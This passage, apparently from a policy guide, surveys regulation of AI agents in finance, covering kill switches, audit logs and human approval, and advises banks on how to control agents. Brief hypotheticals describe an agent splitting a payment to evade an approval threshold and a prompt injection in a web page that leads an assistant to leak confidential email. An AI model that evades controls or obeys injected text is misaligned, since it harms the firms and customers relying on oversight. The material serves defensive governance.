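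Neither Reuters nor DIGIT reports any change to the definition of a kill switch or to the advice on audit trails. The 12 practices cover the same subjects in the same order as before. DIGIT mentions revisions on documentation, transparency and outside suppliers, which could affect what firms record. A firm that copied the June wording into its policies should compare it with the October text before telling a supervisor that it follows the FSB's practices.

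### Guidance from other authorities

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025, six months before the FSB's draft. The report warns that agents may act without human approval or go beyond the authority their user intended, and that their many steps of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

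FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. This list does not mention a kill switch. For generative AI more broadly, FINRA mentions keeping logs of prompts and outputs and tracking which version of a model the firm used and when. FINRA's report creates no new legal requirements.

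US banks have less guidance to follow, because the model risk guidance their regulators revised in April excludes agents. The Bank of England's model risk principles date from May 2023, before agents were common. Under them, a bank should keep an inventory of its models and restrict the use of any with serious faults. A bank can apply both measures to the model inside an agent, but the principles do not cover the tools the agent uses to act.

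| Authority and text | Date | Status | On stopping agents | On recording what agents do | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB, draft sound practices | June 2026 | Consultation on a voluntary menu | Kill switch, from complete shutdown to handover to people; prohibited actions; approval above set values; limited payment access | Audit trails of transactions; records of steps, tools and outcomes | All types of financial institution |
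| FSB, final sound practices | October 2026 | Voluntary menu | Risk-based triggers for approval and closer oversight of higher-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune | Revised advice on documentation, according to DIGIT | All types of financial institution |
| FINRA, 2026 oversight report | December 2025 | Guidance without new requirements | Restrictions on actions; human involvement at chosen points; silent on kill switches for agents | Tracking of actions and decisions | US brokerage firms |
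| Federal Reserve, OCC and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, model risk guidance | April 2026 | Guidance | Silent: excludes agents | Silent: excludes agents | US banks |
| Bank of England, model risk principles | May 2023 | Supervisory expectation | Silent on agents; restrictions on faulty models | Silent on agents; inventory of models | UK banks with approval to use internal models for capital |

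Singapore's guidance could become more demanding than any of these. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions, cover agents, and give firms 12 months to adapt after the authority issues the final version. In June 2026 the FSB still cited the consultation paper. Firms in Singapore should check whether the authority has finalised the guidelines since then, because that would start the 12 months. They can also use a March 2026 risk management toolkit that a group of financial and technology firms produced in a project convened by the authority.

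The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued its *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* in May 2026. The toolkit is written for supervisors, so it affects firms mainly through the questions their own regulator chooses to take from it. A trading firm can read it to see what it may have to explain to its regulator.

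Several other authorities have approached AI through cyber security. In its advice on cyber and technology risk, the FSB refers firms to guidance from the German regulator BaFin (January 2026), a letter to industry from the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (April) and a joint statement on advanced AI models from the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury (May). The joint statement from the EU's three financial authorities also focuses on cyber security. At many firms, guidance like this will go first to the security team. If a different team runs the agents, it should read the guidance too.

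Since 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority has run a scheme in which banks try out generative AI with supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power. It later opened the scheme to other financial sectors, including securities and insurance. A bank that tested an agent in such a scheme could practise stopping it before any customer depended on it.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its own testing schemes. The FCA published it in October 2026 and updated it on 1 December, so copies downloaded before then may be out of date.

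### Where the guidance agrees and differs

The FSB and FINRA both want firms to restrict what an agent can do, decide where a person should be involved and track the agent's actions. Both leave it to the firm to match the controls to the risk. Neither sets numerical limits, such as the longest acceptable time to stop an agent or the shortest acceptable time to keep its records.

The guidance documents differ most in their level of detail and their issuers' enforcement powers. The FSB describes kill switches, payment controls and step-by-step records, but it cannot penalise a firm that ignores them. FINRA offers only a short list of considerations for agents, but it can discipline a brokerage firm that breaks its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping, whether or not an agent was involved. A firm that reads only the FSB's more detailed text might therefore misjudge where its legal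 risk comes from.

A brokerage firm considering how to track an agent's decisions, as FINRA suggests, could reasonably start with the FSB's list of reasoning, tools, data and outcomes. The FSB's practices also fill part of the gap in the April guidance for US banks, which can adopt them without waiting for their regulators to write their own. A bank should record which practices it left out and why, since an examiner is more likely to ask about a missing kill switch than about the 11 practices unrelated to kill switches.

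## What general AI law and guidance require

Under the guidance for financial firms, a bank can decide that it does not need a kill switch, but the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt any system it classes as high-risk. The system must also be able to log events automatically. These are formal rules for firms in every sector, and a large firm that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most agents are not high-risk systems.

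Under the Act, the provider must design the system so that it logs its activity and can be stopped. The deployer must use the system as instructed, supervise it and keep its logs. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

### Logs and the stop button

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help monitor the system after its sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*).

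For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act lists the minimum a log must contain. It has no such list for credit scoring, so the provider has to decide what to log. A log of each applicant's score, the time and the model version might satisfy Article 12 but still not show who allowed the agent to read the applicant's bank statements. Since Article 12 also doesn't require anyone to protect the logs from alteration, a firm could comply with it and still lack an audit trail.

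The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The safe state matters more for an agent than for a model that only produces a score. If a credit agent halts after telling an applicant that the loan is approved but before recording the amount, the bank has made a promise that its systems don't show. To halt safely, the agent would have to pass its unfinished applications to staff, with a note of what it had done.

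The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all of these abilities, which gives a provider some room to argue. The measures must also match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a provider will find it harder to justify a weak stop for an agent than for a simple scoring model. A firm that relies only on partial stops takes a legal risk, because Article 14 refers to the system itself coming to a halt. The article sets no time limit for stopping and does not mention testing the stop button.

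The provider can identify some measures for the deployer to put in place instead of building them all into the product. For example, a software company could sell a bank a credit agent with instructions for cutting off the agent's access to customer data. The bank would then have to build part of the kill switch itself, and should find this out before it signs the contract.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system. If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. For example, a bank that notices its agent giving lower scores to applicants with foreign surnames cannot leave the agent running while the provider investigates.

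According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, the Act treats financial institutions as having fulfilled the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The wording refers only to monitoring, so a bank should assume that it must still suspend a dangerous system.

### How long to keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. If a customer complains eight months after an agent refused a loan, a bank that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have them to examine.

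Under a special provision, financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires, according to Cyberday's *Article 26.6*. In practice, a bank should file the agent's log with the loan record it supports and keep both for the same length of time. If the technology team treats the log as ordinary system data, routine deletion could remove it years before the rest of the file.

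"Under their control" is an important limit because, when an agent runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may hold the only detailed log. The bank's duty would then cover little, but its supervisor and customers will still expect it to explain what happened.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that would give firms until December 2027 for uses such as assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The amendments became law as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

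| Date | What applies | Effect on a firm with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices; duty to support staff's understanding of AI | An agent may not manipulate people in harmful ways or exploit their vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement by the AI Office and national authorities | An agent that talks to customers must tell them that they are dealing with AI |
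| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | Logging, the stop button and log retention become mandatory |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates | The same duties apply to, for example, an agent in a medical device |

The AI Office and national authorities have been enforcing parts of the AI Act since August (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). None of the parts now in force requires a deployer to have a kill switch or keep an agent's logs.

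Older systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. A credit agent that a bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 will be subject to the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption covers a type and model of system, so one lawful installation before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

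This exemption suits fixed software better than an agent. Firms regularly replace an agent's model, rewrite its instructions and give it new tools. The amendments do not specify which of these counts as a significant change. Letting an agent approve loans when it previously only recommended them would probably count. To keep the exemption, a bank might have to leave an agent on an old model that its supplier no longer maintains, which could be more dangerous than complying.

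### Which agents are high-risk

The Act classifies an agent by its purpose, with almost no regard to its autonomy. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, and the 2026 amendments did not change the list. The table applies the list to six agents that a bank might run.

| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores individuals who apply for loans | Yes | Annex III lists assessing the creditworthiness of individuals |
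| Scores companies that apply for loans | No | The entry covers only natural persons |
| Detects payment fraud | Usually not | The credit-scoring entry exempts fraud detection |
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
| Makes payments for the treasury department | No | Annex III does not list payments |
| Researches markets for the bank's own staff | No | It makes no decision about a person in a listed area |

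The credit-scoring agent is the clearest case, but a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person to assess. An agent that only checks whether an applicant has attached three payslips could qualify for this exception. But the Act always treats a system in a listed area as high-risk if it profiles people, as an agent does when it estimates from those payslips whether the applicant will repay. A provider that uses the exception must still document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see.

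The treasury agent could send €50 million to the wrong account in one transaction and still fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act's categories are meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a bank that loses its own money does not directly harm any of these. The invoice agent falls outside the category for the same reason. For both agents, the pressure to build a kill switch comes from the bank's supervisor and the bank's own interest in avoiding losses.

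The research agent is outside the category only while the bank uses it for research. If a manager asks it to rank employees for promotion based on their reports, the bank is using it for a purpose listed in Annex III, even if the software has not changed. A firm should therefore record each agent's permitted uses and block the data that other uses would need, such as personnel files.

A bank that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use also legally becomes its provider. It must then supply the logging and the stop button that the original developer did not design. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the bank documents, information about known failures and technical access. The original provider does not have to do so if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, which gives suppliers a reason to include this exclusion in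 their terms.

Much current use of agents is outside the list of high-risk uses. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), names coding assistants, customer service and office workflows as areas where agents are already changing work. None of these is a high-risk use in itself. The Act exempts some free and open-source systems, but not high-risk ones, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

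### What the EU authorities have published about agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the view that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are enough to cover them. An agent therefore has to meet the same rules as any other system put to the same use. The Commission describes its thinking as preliminary and has invited bids for technical work that includes testing the safety and security of agents.

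The amending regulation refers to "Agentic AI" only once, in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems before their sale. The code shows authorities what kinds of technology an assessor can handle and creates no duty for a firm that runs an agent. The Commission's announcement of its transparency guidelines (European Commission, 2026) mentions agents alongside chatbots as systems that interact with people.

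Guidelines on high-risk classification would be more useful to a firm unsure whether its agent counts as high-risk. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission planned these for 2026, along with guidelines on incident reporting and on responsibilities along the supply chain. A firm should look for the final versions before deciding how to classify an agent.

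The amendments also changed who supervises agents. The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of a system when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If a retailer buys such an agent, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the retailer. The national financial supervisor is normally responsible for a bank's credit-scoring agent. From December 2027, examiners who now ask informally about a kill switch could be checking it against a formal rule.

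The AI Office can order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and to retain data it needs for an investigation. It can also impose daily penalties on companies that do not cooperate. A developer that automatically deletes logs after six months therefore needs a way to pause the deletion.

### Data protection law already applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is already in force and covers any agent that handles personal data, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows them on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on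 the score.

A bank that relies on this permission needs a partial stop that lets staff take a single application away from the agent and decide it themselves while the agent continues with the rest. A shutdown button alone would not allow this. Staff would also need a record of the first decision to review it properly.

Data protection law also limits how much an agent may log. A firm may keep personal data only as far as its purpose requires, and a complete log of a credit agent could contain thousands of people's bank statements. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to other law, data protection law in particular. A firm that logs everything to satisfy one supervisor could therefore break another's rules.

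The French, UK and Spanish data protection authorities have each commented on agents, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. The French authority, the CNIL, links its note to work with its G7 counterparts. Such papers are guidance and create no new duties.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore has published more detailed advice on agents than the EU has. Its government launched IMDA's framework in January 2026 and called it the first comprehensive guide for firms deploying agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June.

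Singapore's framework is voluntary and covers firms in all sectors, whether they build agents or buy them. Firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework is separate from the guidelines that Singapore's financial regulator has proposed, so a bank there should read both.

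IMDA advises firms to design ways to "take agents offline and limit their potential scope of impact" when they malfunction. Under its guidance, a minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. IMDA suggests terminating the agent and switching to a fallback if the malfunction is catastrophic.

IMDA also covers the case where nobody is available to intervene, which the EU's stop button does not address. If the people who approve an agent's actions cannot be reached, the system should refuse the action by default. The invoice agent's large payments would then wait until morning if the night shift did not answer. A late payment is usually much easier to correct than a wrong one. IMDA wants firms to enforce such limits in the surrounding software where possible, because the model may not follow instructions.

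Firms also need to maintain their manual fallback. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a job by hand once agents have taken it over. Regular practice without the agent would reduce that risk, though it takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

IMDA recommends logging each step of an agent's work and its exchanges with other agents, giving priority to risky activities such as financial transactions. Each agent should have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The firm should also record whether an agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user. If an agent can act for 20 members of the treasury team, its name alone does not show who authorised a payment.

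IMDA asks firms to make sure that nobody can delete the records of failures and problematic behaviour, which goes further than the FSB's draft or Article 12. Taken literally, this may protect too little, because the payment on the forged invoice looks normal until the real supplier complains, and somebody could delete its record before then. A firm should protect the records of all consequential actions from the start. IMDA does not set a retention period or a maximum time for stopping an agent.

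One of its case studies combines both controls. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the total it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any it doesn't allow. A tamper-proof log records each step, including the blocked ones.

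The FSB's draft does not mention caps like the total limit. The blocked attempts are useful evidence because they may reveal a fault or an attack before any money has moved. The description comes from the company's contribution to the framework and gives no error rates, so it shows that the design is possible but not how well it works. Payroll is also an easier case than invoices, because a firm knows in advance whom it will pay and roughly how much.

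### Standards in the United States and a general law in Korea

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary technical standards for firms. In early 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and receive authority to act. The centre also asked how firms could keep tamper-proof logs and link an agent's action to the person who authorised it.

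NIST cannot fine a bank that ignores its work, but its standards often end up in contracts and audits. A firm that runs agents from four suppliers may currently have to block each one in a different way and piece together four kinds of log. Common standards for identity would solve this problem. Until NIST finishes its work, a firm can at least ask suppliers to give each agent a separate identity.

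South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is binding but not specific to agents. It sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, including AI used for loan screening. The firms it covers must arrange human oversight of these systems and keep records of what they did to make them safe. As in the EU, an agent that screens loans is therefore much more likely to face specific duties than one that pays invoices.

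### Laws for the companies that develop models

Several prominent American measures apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

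The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A bank that builds an invoice agent on one of these companies' models is not a frontier developer and has not signed the accord. Its agent's mistakes would not normally count as critical safety incidents either, because SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. A loss of £250,000 from payments to the wrong accounts would be far below that level.

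The EU's rules for the most powerful models similarly require providers to manage risks that include the models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents, according to the European Commission. A model's autonomy and ability to use tools can also help determine whether these stricter rules apply. The provider keeps these duties when a bank builds something on the model.

These measures can still affect the bank. It can read a developer's published framework before choosing a model, and an outside audit may reveal weaknesses that the bank could not find itself. A developer may also restrict or withdraw a model after an incident, which would stop the bank's agents without warning. But the developer's framework does not cover who at the bank may block a payment. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the accord also do not entitle the bank to the developer's logs, so it has to negotiate for them in its contract.

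## Deciding what each agent may do and who may stop it

A bank has to decide for itself who may block an agent's payments, and it can do so only for agents it knows it has, so it starts by listing every agent. It then gives each one an identifier and a named owner, writes down what the agent may and may not do, and cuts its permissions to match. Finally, it sets the approval points and names the people who may stop the agent. The order matters because the bank can't tell which permissions to cut until it has decided what the agent is for.

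### Finding the agents

The agents a bank built are the easiest to find, since someone had to request funding for them. Agents inside purchased software are harder to find because a supplier can add one to an accounting package in a routine update, and staff may notice only a new button. The FSB also warns of "shadow AI", tools that employees adopt without permission.

A questionnaire to each department will miss many of these agents. The bank should also check the accounts and access keys that software uses to log in to its systems, because most agents need one to do anything. This check won't find an agent that uses an employee's login, but unusual activity may reveal it, such as working at 4 a.m. or opening 50 files a minute.

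Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, warns that firms could escape controls by calling an agent a "workflow tool" or a "copilot". The company proposes a test based on what the software can do rather than what it is called: plan a task with several steps, choose and use tools, keep track of its progress, and act on other systems without a person's instruction for each step.

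The word "autonomous" is no more reliable. A June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave their agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. In the UK authorities' survey, only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy. The surveys covered different firms, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counted as autonomy. A bank's list should therefore describe agents by their actions, such as "sends payments", rather than by adjectives.

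The list should also show which agents pass work to each other. Ramasamy, who responded to the FSB as an individual, argues that the main risk in such systems arises at the hand-off, and that an inventory organised by model tends to miss it. Suppose one agent reads invoices and passes the account numbers to a second agent, which makes the payments. The designers of each agent may have assumed that the other agent checks the numbers, so one person should be responsible for the whole chain.

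### What to write down

For the invoice agent, the bank's entry might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | INV-07, with a login that nothing else uses |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, by name, and a named deputy |
| Purpose | Pay bills for office equipment |
| May do | Read invoices and contracts; draft payments; pay the account number in the contract |
| May not do | Change a supplier's details; create logins; alter its own records |
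| Needs approval for | A new supplier; an account number that differs from the contract; more than £20,000 in a day |
| Who may stop it | The duty managers in payments and security, at any hour |
| Review this entry when | The model, tools, instructions or purpose change |

The agent's owner should be the person who runs the work it does, because that person can tell whether a payment makes sense. The people who built the agent may be slow to see its faults, so the FSB's draft assigns monitoring to staff who took no part in designing the agent.

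Some actions are dangerous mainly in combination. An agent that can both change a supplier's account number and pay the supplier can commit fraud alone, so banks usually split those two jobs between employees. The ban on creating logins has a similar purpose. The FSB describes a British industry group's library of test scenarios, including one in which an attacker uses agents to create staff accounts and then steals data and money through them.

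The bank should enforce these bans through permissions as far as it can. The FSB's principle of minimum access also covers sub-agents, so one that only reads invoices should not inherit permission to pay them. Permissions can also change with circumstances. If the bank opens the agent's access to the payment system only when a checked draft is waiting, an attacker who takes over the agent at night will usually find that access closed.

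Even a careful list of permitted actions leaves gaps. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent may take an unexpected action while pursuing its assigned goal, and that staff may struggle to spot the resulting weakness in real time. Suppose the bank requires approval for any payment above £10,000 and tells the agent to clear a backlog quickly. The agent could avoid the approval requirement by splitting an £18,400 invoice into two permitted payments of £9,200. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI*, a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator that sets no policy, distinguishes control over outcomes from control over permitted actions. Here the bank could control the outcome by limiting the total it pays each supplier in a day without approval.

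An entry can also go out of date as soon as the agent changes. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, advises firms to reassess their controls whenever they update an agent's model, connect a new tool, change its instructions or widen its mandate, with more effort for riskier changes. A corrected spelling in the instructions needs only a quick check, while a new connection to the payment system requires the firm to decide every entry in the table again.

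### Who may stop it, and who may restart it

The people who may stop an agent need the authority to do it alone. If the invoice agent makes 30 wrong payments an hour, each worth £2,000, every hour of consultation costs £60,000. If a duty manager notices at 1 a.m. but has to wait for a committee at 9 a.m., £480,000 will leave the bank in the meantime. A mistaken stop would only delay some invoices until the morning. The duty manager should therefore be free to stop the agent on suspicion, and the bank should not punish a stop that turns out to have been unnecessary.

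Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it. Someone first has to find the cause of the problem, and the owner should then approve the restart. Otherwise, a manager with a growing pile of unpaid invoices will be tempted to switch a faulty agent back on.

Round-the-clock cover will become more important as agents work for longer. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that Derek Waldron, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, has spoken publicly about plans for agents that run alone for hours. He also noted that longer-running agents are not yet secure enough for corporate use. Such an agent could easily still be running after the person who started it has gone home, so whoever is on duty should have the authority to stop it, with a second person available if that person is ill or busy.

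If an agent defends the bank's network, stopping it wrongly could do as much harm as stopping it too late. The bank might let a duty officer immediately withdraw the agent's power to lock customer accounts, but require a second officer's agreement to shut the agent down completely. Both officers must be on shift, because the bank could not shut the agent down if the second officer were asleep.

### One model in three uses

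A bank with hundreds of agents can't give them all this much attention, so it has to rank them. Certavixx Technologies illustrates how with one model that a bank uses to summarise research for staff, recommend credit decisions to a human underwriter, and execute payments for the treasury. The bank has given the model very different powers in each use.

| | Summarises research | Recommends credit decisions | Executes payments |
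|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | Low, unless staff act on an error | One loan at a time | Possibly millions in one payment |
| Can the bank undo a mistake? | Yes, by correcting the summary | Partly: it can reconsider a refusal, but the applicant may have lost a house | Often not |
| Speed of harm | As fast as staff read | As fast as the underwriter decides | Seconds |
| Reach into other systems | Research documents | Applicants' financial records | The payment system |
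| Suitable controls | Read-only access and spot checks | The underwriter decides, with checks for unfair patterns | Caps, approval points and a stop at any hour |

If the bank set its controls by the label "generative AI", it would either require too many approvals for the research assistant or leave the payments agent almost unrestricted. JPMorganChase also told the FSB that it supports practices proportionate to a system's use and impact. A large bank has an interest in lighter controls for most of its systems, but proportionality also implies heavier controls for the few that can do serious damage.

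The research assistant belongs in the first column only if its access is as limited as its task. The FSB warns about agents with minor tasks and dangerous access, a combination that is easy to overlook in a tool nobody considers risky. Suppose staff connect the assistant to their email to send out its summaries. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a web page the assistant reads, telling it to forward the bank's confidential messages about a planned takeover. Its owner still believes it only summarises research, but with access to email it needs controls closer to those of the payments agent.

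The technology still matters somewhat. A conventional payment program with the same access would tend to repeat the same mistake, which testers can find and fix, but an agent may take a route that no tester tried. A bank should therefore base the strictness of its controls on the agent's powers, and consider the agent's technology when deciding how to test those controls.

Certavixx Technologies also wanted the FSB to name failings that good practice elsewhere cannot offset, including unrestricted access to customers' money and an untested emergency stop. A bank can adopt such a minimum itself, so that an excellent training programme, for example, could not make up for an untested emergency stop on a payments agent.

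### The dispute over human approval

The most contested question is when a person should have to approve an agent's actions. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England thinks it is unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an agent takes. Alexander reported that officials from the Bank and the FSB suggested in May that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability. But in its final text in October, the FSB called for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk cases and clear triggers for approval.

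The main practical objection to having a person approve every step is that the checking uses up most of the time the agent was supposed to save. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, complained that expectations about human involvement were unclear and said they can seem "fundamentally at odds with agentic AI". Universal approval can also blur accountability. If a clerk approves 1,000 payments a day and one is fraudulent, the bank can blame the clerk, even though the manager who set that workload made the mistake almost inevitable.

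The argument for requiring more approval is that some actions cannot be undone. Approval before a payment can keep the money in the account, whereas accountability afterwards helps the bank find out who was at fault. The Express Tribune links policymakers' concern to incidents in which AI systems got around safeguards. Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that in June the FSB had already "strongly" encouraged boards to consider safeguards against the risks of AI, including agents.

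The two positions are largely compatible, since Breeden rejects approval of every action and the FSB asks for approval of some. A bank can satisfy both by letting most actions through and holding the few that are large, unusual or irreversible. Neither position settles exactly which actions need approval, or whether the person approving them will notice a problem.

The FSB's draft lists the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" among common misconceptions and warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It gives no figures for how often reviewers miss errors. That rate matters for systems like one in the FSB's 2026 case studies, an assistant that a medium-sized bank built to extract financial data and draft credit proposals for small businesses. The assistant cut the time for a preliminary proposal from over a day to 15 minutes. It extracted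 data with over 80% accuracy, and the bank's credit approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable reference material.

Accuracy of over 80% could still leave almost a fifth of the extracted data wrong, so it is essential that approvers check it. The assistant matched manual review at finding inconsistencies and signs of fraud in every test case. But the FSB does not report how many of the assistant's own errors the approvers caught, and approvers can find a draft useful without having checked it. A bank that relies on approval should measure how many errors its approvers catch by adding known errors to the queue.

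Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* raises the question of what happens when there is no longer a human in the loop. The review, which the FCA published, found the UK's existing framework sound, so a senior manager would still be accountable for the agent. In practice, that manager should be able to explain why the actions that nobody checked did not need checking.

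### Ninety-five reviewers or three

Suppose an agent at a large bank makes 10,000 payments a day and a person needs four minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take about 667 hours a day, so the bank would need about 95 reviewers working seven hours each. Reviewing only 3% of the payments, or 300 a day, would take 20 hours and need about three reviewers.

The results then depend on which 300 payments the bank chooses to review. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 payments are wrong, each worth £1,000, and 18 of those 20 go to a new supplier or a changed account number. Suppose also that a reviewer costs £250 a day and, for now, that they catch every wrong payment they see.

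| What people review | Reviewers | Wrong payments they see | Daily loss | Loss plus reviewers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| All 10,000 payments | 95 | 20 | £0 | £23,750 |
| The 300 with new suppliers or changed account numbers | 3 | 18 | £2,000 | £2,750 |
| 300 at random | 3 | 0.6 on average | £19,400 | £20,150 |
| The 300 largest | 3 | 0 | £20,000 | £20,750 |

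The last three rows have the same number of reviewers, and in each case the bank could tell a supervisor that people review 3% of payments. But the share of the loss prevented ranges from none to 90%, depending on which payments they review. Reviewing the largest payments fails here because the fraudsters keep their invoices small, though it could be the best choice for different errors. A single wrong payment of £5 million would outweigh everything in the table, so the bank should also hold very large payments.

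Full review also looks better in the table than it would be in practice. Each of the 95 reviewers would check about 105 payments a day and see a wrong one roughly once a week, which makes it hard to stay alert. With the well-chosen 300, each of the three reviewers would see about six wrong payments a day. They would still miss some, and if they missed a third of the 18, the daily loss would rise from £2,000 to £8,000.

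Random checks can still reveal errors that the triggers were not designed to find. The bank could reserve 50 of its 300 reviews for them. If an update to the agent made one payment in 50 go wrong, those checks would find about one error on the first day. They would rarely catch a fault that affected two payments in 10,000, so the bank would have to wait for suppliers to complain about it.

### Signs that the arrangements have failed

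An examiner, or a bank's own auditor, can find the commonest failures without understanding how the model works.

An auditor can start by looking for agents without an owner, picking ten of the logins that software uses and asking who is responsible for each. A shared mailbox or a former employee does not count as an owner. An agent without an owner may keep its access for years because nobody has a reason to remove that access.

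Shared credentials are just as easy to check for, by comparing the number of agents with the number of logins. The worst case is an agent that uses an employee's login. Blocking the agent then locks out the employee, and the bank's records show the agent's payments as made by a person who may never have seen them.

The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends, but an approval rate near 100% can be correct. In the example, a perfect reviewer of all 10,000 payments would approve 99.8% of them, almost the same as someone who approved everything without looking. Of the 300 well-chosen payments, a perfect reviewer would approve 94%, so a rate of 100% would be alarming. Review time is often a better clue. Reviewing 300 payments properly takes 20 hours, so reviewers who finish in 40 minutes are spending eight seconds on each.

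Finally, the auditor can call the night shift and ask who would stop the payments agent if it went wrong right now. The person on duty should be able to answer "I would" and explain how. If that person must write to a committee first, the agent will keep making payments at least until the committee meets.

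## Building and testing a kill switch

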